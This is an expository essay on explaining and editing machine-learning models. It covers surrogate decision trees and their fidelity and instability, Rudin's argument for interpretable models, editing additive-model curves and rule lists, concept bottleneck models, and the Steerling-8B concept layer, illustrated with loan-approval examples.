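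The bank can measure fidelity on new applicants as soon as they apply, because it only needs to compare the tree's decisions with the network's. To measure accuracy, it has to wait to see who repays. The fidelity check can't detect problems with kinds of applicant who haven't appeared yet.

The bank could invent such applicants in advance, but many might be impossible. Burger generated variations of US census records by adding random noise to five numerical features, and about 73% broke a physical constraint, for example by having a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between features made no difference. Most people in the data have neither capital gains nor capital losses, and adding noise to a zero makes it negative half the time. With two such features, about three quarters of the variations will contain at least one impossible value. Resampling real records avoids this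 but produces no combinations the bank hasn't already seen.

### Different trees from the same network

Distilling the same network twice can produce two different trees. Suppose that in one sample of applicants, testing income reduces entropy by 0.420 and testing employment reduces it by 0.415. A slightly different sample could reverse the order, which would put employment at the top of the tree and might change every test below it.

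In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) measured how often distilling the same model produces different trees. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many trees, on each of eight data sets. They then distilled each forest into a single tree 100 times, using a new set of artificial cases each time. On five of the data sets, all 100 trees were different. On the other three, there were 70, 93 and 99 different trees.

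To reduce this instability, they generate more cases whenever two tests are too close to choose between reliably. With up to 500,000 cases for each test, the number of different trees fell to between 4 and 41, depending on the data set. The stabilised trees agreed with the forests about as often as the unstable ones did, so a fidelity score would not have revealed the instability.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extend the idea to other kinds of surrogate. Suppose two candidate surrogates' average errors differ by d, and the difference between their errors varies from case to case with a standard deviation of σ. To be reasonably sure that another sample would favour the same candidate, the developers need

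$$n>\frac{2Z_\alpha^2\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

cases, where Z_α is about 1.64 if they accept a 5% chance of a different result. If σ is 0.5 and d is 0.005, they need about 54,000 cases. Halving d quadruples that number.

On a breast-cancer data set, the most common tree appeared in only 11 of 100 repetitions with 1,000 artificial cases each. The first test was sometimes on a tumour's radius and sometimes on its perimeter. With samples of up to 100,000 cases, one tree appeared 94 times, with radius as its first test. This doesn't establish that the forest relied more on radius, because radius and perimeter are nearly the same measurement and a larger sample can make developers choose the same substitute feature every time. The researchers also counted two trees as the same if they tested the same features in the same places, even if the thresholds differed, so a debt limit could move from 20 to 24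 between repetitions of a tree counted as stable.

Surrogates can also have the same score but make different errors. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) took at least 30 trees from a random forest. Each tree was right on exactly 35 of the same 50 cases, but the trees gave different answers on individual cases. Similarly, two surrogates that each match a network on 96.5% of 1,000 applicants could disagree with each other on as many as 70. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) calls this the *Rashomon effect* and warns that equally accurate surrogates can give conflicting explanations of one system.

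Suppose an officer changes the debt limit, developers retrain the network, and the new tree has no debt test. The edit may have had an unexpected effect, or the new sample may have produced a different tree. To tell these apart, the bank can distil the original network many times and see how much its trees vary without any edit. Poyiadzi and colleagues use a similar check for local surrogates, fitting 500 of them to different samples around the same case and plotting how much their weights vary.

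Stability can be a misleading measure. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) measures stability with the Rand index, the share of pairs of cases that two trees either both put in the same leaf or both separate. The paper assumes that trees with identical groupings have the same interpretation. But in the example of postcodes and income bands, the two trees would group everyone identically and have a perfect Rand index while giving different reasons.

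All these checks also hold the original model fixed. If developers retrained the network on slightly different repayment records, it might make different decisions, and a perfectly stable distillation method would reproduce the difference. In both papers, Zhou and colleagues leave this source of variation to future work.

### A good copy can be a poor guide to the world

A surrogate can match a model closely and still predict the real outcomes much less accurately than the model does. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R-squared of 0.92. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78, so it was more accurate than the surrogate trained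 on the network's predictions.

Eshbaugh's explanation is that the network's advantage lay in the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed. That explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the other linear model. For ordinary linear fits to the same records,

$$\text{surrogate}=\text{fit to costs}-\text{fit to the network's errors}$$

where an error is the true cost minus the network's prediction. If the network's errors follow no linear pattern, the last term is zero and the two linear models are identical. Otherwise, the surrogate copies the pattern, while the direct fit avoids it. Here the pattern would have to account for 0.11 of the 0.13 that the network left unexplained. A trained network would not normally leave so large and simple an error, so differences between the records used for fitting and for scoring may have widened the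 gap. Eshbaugh also reports only single values for this experiment, so its exact figures deserve less weight than the general point.

A second experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on homes in the middle 80% of the income range and also tested them on the lowest and highest 10%.

| Homes by income | Fidelity (R-squared) | Network's typical error | Surrogate's typical error |
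|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

For the highest incomes, fidelity was as good as in the middle range, but the network's error had nearly doubled and the surrogate was now more accurate than the network. For the lowest incomes, fidelity collapsed although the network was still almost as accurate as before. A bank that monitored only fidelity would have missed the network's failure at high incomes and might have wrongly suspected one at low incomes.

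This matters when an officer uses a tree to learn about borrowers. If the tree has a rule refusing anyone with a debt of 20 or more, it may describe the network's policy correctly, but it doesn't show that such borrowers fail to repay. If the officer knows that many of them do repay, either the network or the tree could be wrong. Correcting the tree is enough if only the tree is wrong, but if the network is wrong, the bank must also change the network's decisions.

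To see which is at fault, the bank can use the same held-out borrowers to test the network, the surrogate and a simple model trained directly on repayments. But the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so if the network wrongly refuses a whole group, there may be no records that would reveal the mistake.

### When an approximate explanation is good enough

A surrogate with less than perfect fidelity is wrong about some cases by definition. Its defenders accept this and argue that it can still be good enough for a stated purpose. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe users with different needs. One might choose a region and ask for the most accurate formula with only a few features, while another might set a minimum accuracy and see how large a region a simple formula can cover. *Context-Adaptive Inference* includes the purpose in the definition of a good surrogate g:

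$$\min_g\;\bigl[\text{error of } g \text{ on } U+\lambda\times\text{complexity of } g\bigr]$$

Here U is the *use set*, the cases people will use the explanation for, and λ sets how much simplicity matters. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) adds that the region used to fit a local surrogate determines what its explanation means. Developers therefore need to decide what the explanation is for before they fit the surrogate.

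A surrogate that suits one purpose can fail at another. *ShapShift* (2026) uses a tree to explain why a model's average prediction differs between two sets of data. Trees grown in the usual way, to match the model's individual decisions, often left too much of that difference unexplained to be usable.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) defends using many imperfect explanations together. It defines a set of explanations in which each is close to the true one and helps a model predict nearly as well as possible. Using many explanations is a reasonable response to multiplicity, since a test that appears in most of the trees is less likely to be an accident of one sample. But a bank doesn't know the true explanation, so it can't measure how close any tree is to it. If all the trees use the same substitute feature, their agreement isn't evidence that they describe the model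 correctly.

For loans, a tree with 93% fidelity may be enough to give new staff a rough idea of the network's decisions or to suggest which features to test. But an officer who wants to raise the debt limit from 20 to 30 needs a tree that matches the network for applicants with debts near and between those limits, in every district the change would affect. Changing debt alone should also change the network's decisions. A tree that meets these conditions could support the edit even if it describes low-income applicants badly.

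The standard also depends on whether the tree will replace the original model. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou and colleagues accept that a tree partly shaped by chance can still explain its own decisions. But if people want to use the tree to understand the original model, distilling that model again should produce the same explanation.

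## When is it better to edit the model itself?

When a bank uses a decision tree to make its lending decisions, an officer's edit to the tree applies to the next applicant, and there is no separate network that the tree has to match. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of attaching explanations to models that nobody can read.

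### Rudin's argument

If an explanation matched a model perfectly, the bank could discard the model and use the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes a tenth of its decisions, and the officer can't tell which ones. Rudin adds that even an explanation that closely matches the model's decisions can rely on features that stand in for the ones the model uses.

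Rudin's argument applies to explanations that try to reproduce all of a model's decisions, as surrogates do. A narrower explanation can be entirely true. For example, the bank can run its network and confirm that an applicant would have got the loan with a debt of 19. But that fact gives the officer nothing to edit, so the argument is stronger for people who want to change a model than for those who want to understand one decision.

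Rudin also gives practical reasons, many drawn from COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. The system also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who can't see how the model works may not know to allow for that. Rudin reports that three rules based only on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

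### What readability costs

Rudin calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth for structured data with meaningful features, such as incomes and debts. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Reading the models helped the team find problems in the data, and correcting those problems improved the predictions significantly.

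Much of this evidence comes from Rudin's own projects, and interpretable models are sometimes less accurate. Craven and Shavlik's trees were 1.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks they imitated. If a bank finds that an interpretable model loses negligible accuracy on its own borrowers, it has little reason to keep the network and edit a surrogate.

Readable models often lose more accuracy on text and images, where a single word or pixel means little. For example, in Grari and colleagues' diagnosis task, a tree that tested for individual words was much less accurate than a BERT model. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can make deep learning models readable in some ways without losing accuracy.

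A model can also be open to inspection but too large to read. Sheh and Monteath point out that a printout of every weight in a neural network would accurately describe how it makes decisions but would be useless to a person. The rectified tree with 57,826 nodes is also too large for a person to read.

*Boosted trees*, which add up the outputs of many small trees, are a harder case because people can read each tree but not the combined model. *An Interactive Machine Learning Framework* (Lee, Johnson and Cheng, 2016) describes a program that lets users edit such a model directly. A user can remove a test from one tree, or from the same path in every tree, and the program then updates the model with that edit as a constraint. Each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so if an officer removed a postcode test from only one tree, a later tree could reintroduce it. Editing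 every tree helps prevent this. Lee and colleagues also found that many of the trees shared the same paths, so users could simplify the model considerably.

### Editing a curve

A *generalized additive model* is more flexible than a small tree but still readable. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. For a yes/no outcome with probability p, the usual formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$$

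where β₀ is a constant and f₁ is the curve for the first feature. The program can draw every curve on the screen, and the drawings are the model. Some versions add terms for pairs of features that interact.

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for editing these curves. Its example is a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors expect the risk to rise gradually between the ages of 81 and 87, so they select that part of the age curve and replace it with a straight line. Users can also flatten part of a curve or make it rise steadily.

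Suppose the age curve has a value of 0.6 at 81, 1.5 at 84 and 1.2 at 87. The straight line from 0.6 to 1.2 passes through 0.9 at age 84, so the edit lowers the total by 0.6 for every 84-year-old. The effect on the predicted risk depends on the rest of the patient's record:

| Patient aged 84 | Total from everything else | Risk before the edit | Risk after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | −2.5 | 26.9% | 16.8% |
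| Mildly ill | −4.5 | 4.7% | 2.7% |

If the hospital gives extra monitoring to anyone with a risk above 20%, the first patient loses that monitoring and the second patient's care stays the same. The doctor can't see this from the age curve alone. GAM Changer therefore has a panel that describes the patients an edit affects and can show whether they come mostly from one group. Another panel updates the model's performance scores after each edit, and a third records the edits so users can compare or undo them and write down their reasons.

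An edit can be right even if it lowers the model's performance score. Suppose doctors treat pneumonia patients with asthma sooner, and fewer of them die as a result. A model trained on their records would learn that asthma lowers the risk of death. A hospital that used this model to decide whom to treat first would put patients with asthma in danger. A doctor should remove that effect even though the model will then fit the old records less well. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a user study and more examples of editing with *GAM Changer*, which it presents as a way to align models with people's values as well as their knowledge.

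### When an exact display misleads

The curves show exactly how the model computes its output, but they can still mislead someone who wants to edit it. If two features nearly always occur together, the data determine their combined effect but not how to divide it between them.

Suppose again that the people in the bank's records who live in certain postcodes are exactly those in the lowest income band. The bank approves anyone whose total is above zero, and the rest of the application contributes 1.5. Four additive models could then make identical decisions on every record:

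| Model | Effect of low income | Effect of postcode | Total | Total without the postcode curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | −0.5 (deny) | −0.5 (deny) |
| B | −1 | −1 | −0.5 (deny) | 0.5 (approve) |
| C | 0 | −2 | −0.5 (deny) | 1.5 (approve) |
| D | −3 | +1 | −0.5 (deny) | −1.5 (deny) |

An officer might delete the postcode curve to stop the model from penalising poorer districts. In model D, this would make the applicants' totals worse, because the postcode curve was offsetting part of an exaggerated income penalty. Each display is faithful to its own model, but none shows how much postcodes or incomes really affect repayment.

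Retraining without postcodes wouldn't help these applicants either, because income would account for the whole effect in the new model, as it does in model A. The officer therefore has to decide how much a low income should count, then check the result for people in the affected districts. A panel like GAM Changer's could help by showing that everyone affected by the postcode edit also has a low income.

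### Editing and choosing rules

Vojíř and Kliegr (2020), in *Editable Machine Learning Models?*, built an editor for lists of if-then rules. Users can add, delete, change and reorder the rules, then test the edited list on a data set. The first rule that fits a case decides it, and a default rule at the end covers everything else. The bank's tree can be written as such a list:

1. If debt is at least 20, deny.
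2. If income is at least 40, approve.
3. Otherwise, deny.

The officer can make the usual edit by changing 20 to 30 in the first rule. But swapping the first two rules, without rewording either, would approve everyone with an income of at least 40, however large their debts. A user therefore can't judge a rule without reading the ones above it.

The editor orders rules mainly by *confidence*, the share of matching cases for which the rule gives the right outcome. It breaks ties by *support*, the share of all cases that fit both the rule's conditions and its outcome. The user moves a rule by changing these numbers, which then no longer describe the data. Vojíř and Kliegr also cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw both numbers almost ignored support. Someone who ignores support might prefer a rule that was right for three applicants out of three to one that was right for 950 out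 of 1,000.

People don't always approve of short rules. Vojíř and Kliegr cite evidence that smaller models can be quicker to apply but seem less plausible. In another study they describe, rules that students wrote by hand were less accurate on average than those a program learned.

A user can also choose from many trees that are about equally accurate instead of editing one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the *Rashomon set*, the often large collection of models whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best. If the best tree misclassifies 10% of borrowers and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every tree with an error rate of up to 11%.

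TimberTrek, a visualisation tool from 2022, displays many such trees and groups them by the tests they share, so an expert can look for one that makes sense. This is safer than editing a threshold by hand, because developers have already measured the accuracy of every option. But all the trees fit the old data, so if the bank wants a policy that its records don't support, the set may not include the tree it needs.

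### Correcting a concept

A readable model can also use features that another model has learned to recognise, as SemTree does with its judge's answers. *Concept bottleneck models*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, put both parts into one system:

$$x\ \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ }\ c\ \xrightarrow{\ \psi\ }\ y$$

The first part, φ, turns an input x, such as an image or letter, into scores c for named concepts. The second part, ψ, computes the decision y from those scores alone. Developers need training examples with labels for both the concepts and the decision.

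Suppose a bank's model reads applicants' letters and scores two concepts from 0 to 1, and the bank approves a loan if the total is above zero:

$$\text{total}=-3+4\times\text{steady job}+1\times\text{missed payment explained}$$

For one letter, the model scores "steady job" at 0.2 and "missed payment explained" at 0.9. The total is −1.3, so the model refuses the loan. The officer notices that the letter mentions a permanent contract and changes the "steady job" score to 1. The total rises to 1.9 and the model approves the loan.

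Like a corrected answer in SemTree, this affects only one applicant. To change the policy for everyone, the officer would instead edit the weight of 4. Both edits have exact effects on the total, as long as the concept scores mean what their names suggest.

### Leakage

The scores can carry information that their names don't mention, a problem called *leakage*. If developers train both parts of the model together, φ can improve the final predictions by hiding useful information in the concept scores. Suppose it gives applicants with steady jobs a score of 0.9 in most districts but only 0.6 in certain postcodes. If neither letter explains a missed payment, the totals are:

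$$-3+4\times0.9=0.6\ \text{(approve)}\qquad\qquad -3+4\times0.6=-0.6\ \text{(deny)}$$

The model's arithmetic correctly shows that a higher job score would have changed the refusal. But the score was lower because of the postcode, and an officer who saw 0.6 would probably think the letter was a little vague. Madsen and colleagues describe this as a failure of the concept's meaning, because the numerical explanation can be right even when the concept's name is incomplete.

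Leakage can also make a justified correction worsen a decision. In a medical model, a score of 0.7 rather than 0.9 for a visible symptom might also reflect how severe it is. If a doctor confirms the symptom and changes the score to 1, the change erases that information.

Koh and colleagues address this by training the two parts separately, with ψ trained on the true concept labels. If ψ is given only 0 or 1 for "steady job", it can't learn that 0.6 means a certain postcode. However, φ could still underrate steady jobs in that postcode because of bias in its training. The bank should therefore compare the scores of applicants from different districts whose jobs are known to be equally secure.

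### A language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs, an AI company, built a concept layer into a language model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the model's release in February. Just before the model chooses each word, it divides its internal state h into three parts:

$$h=\hat{k}+\hat{u}+\varepsilon$$

Here k̂ comes from about 33,000 concepts that the developers named before training, û comes from about 100,000 that the model learned on its own, and ε is the remainder. The score for each possible word is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so the program can calculate how much each concept contributed to that score.

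The sum is exact by definition, because ε equals h minus the other two parts, so it would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. An edit to a concept takes effect only if the program keeps ε fixed, because recalculating ε afterwards would cancel the edit. To make the model depend on its concepts, Madsen and colleagues randomly removed ε during part of the training and penalised concepts that failed to match their labels.

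Guide Labs reports that named and unnamed concepts together account for over 84% of the contributions to the model's word scores. This figure adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. Suppose the named concepts contributed 4 to a word's score, the unnamed ones −4 and the remainder 1. The concepts' share would be 89%, even though they cancelled out and the whole score came from the remainder. A better test is to delete the remainder, and Guide Labs found that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues tried training without a remainder, the model's abilities suffered enough that they kept the remainder.

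The results partly answer the objection that readable models can't handle language. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. In smaller experiments with and without the concept layer, Madsen and colleagues found that the layer reduced performance, but the loss did not grow with scale. After training to follow instructions, however, Steerling averaged 33.6% on another set of benchmarks, compared with 51.7% to 55.4% for the three best models of similar size. It was trained on less data than many of its competitors, so the concept layer may not explain the whole gap.

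Madsen and colleagues then tested whether users could control the text by strengthening a concept. They added the concept's direction to the model's internal state in several layers. Later layers can respond to this change, so its final effect is harder to predict than that of an edit to the sum. A language model scored the resulting texts from 0 to 2 on quality and on how strongly they expressed the concept.

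| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering before extra training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering after extra training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

At first, about a third of the concepts stayed inactive, however strongly the researchers pushed them. They concluded that the model had never learned to respond to such changes, so they added practice with steering to the next stage of training. The steered texts then expressed the concepts more strongly but were still worse than those from a simple prompt. The researchers tested the prompt only on the earlier version, so the table doesn't show which method works better on the later one.

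### An outside test

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing Steerling's concepts could correct medical errors. The model read descriptions of patients and had to recognise those in danger. For each type of danger, the researchers found the 20 concepts whose activity differed most between cases the model had caught and cases it had missed, then changed those concepts' scores. The table covers 132 dangerous cases written by a doctor. Before the edits, the model had missed 85 of them and caught 47.

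| Edit | Missed cases corrected | Caught cases lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set relevant concepts to zero | 17 | 25 | −8 |
| Set relevant concepts to a high but normal level | 19 | 24 | −5 |
| Set random concepts to zero | 26 | 29 | −3 |

Every edit did more harm than good, and editing the relevant concepts worked no better than editing random ones. Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of the concept scores were below 0.01, and suggest that the concepts contributed too little for the edits to matter. This conflicts with Guide Labs' figure of 84%, although that figure also includes the unnamed concepts, which the researchers did not edit.

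The test was hard for Steerling, which could barely do the task before any edits. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. Its original answers also involved random sampling. After the edit to random concepts, the model caught 31% of the cases it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously caught, which is close to what one would expect if it had answered again at random. The study is therefore good evidence that these edits were not a usable repair, but weaker evidence about concept layers in models that can do the task.

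Basu and colleagues had more success with Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model without named concepts. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal states when it caught a danger and when it missed one, then added a large multiple of that difference to its internal state. This corrected 19 of 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. A useful intervention therefore doesn't need a concept layer, although this one left about three quarters of the missed cases uncorrected.

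### Clarity

In June 2026, Guide Labs opened an invitation-only preview of Clarity, a chatbot based on the instruction-following version of Steerling. Plant and Guo (2026) show in *Introducing Clarity* how a user can click on a passage to see which concepts contributed to it, strengthen or suppress a concept, and compare the new answer with the old one. When they asked about African fauna and strengthened "Marine Sea Life", the answer shifted to fish.

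In a more serious example, the chatbot described a computer scientist as a man. Plant and Guo suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", and the new description was gender neutral. They write that this makes them more confident that the chatbot can support hiring.

The example doesn't justify that confidence. Steerling suppresses a concept partly by lowering the scores of the words most closely associated with it. A model could therefore stop writing "he" and still prefer male candidates. The unnamed concepts may also carry information about gender, and Madsen and colleagues' measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts nearly doubled when they trained the model to follow instructions. An employer could check by submitting identical applications under men's and women's names, with and without the concept suppressed, and comparing the model's recommendations.
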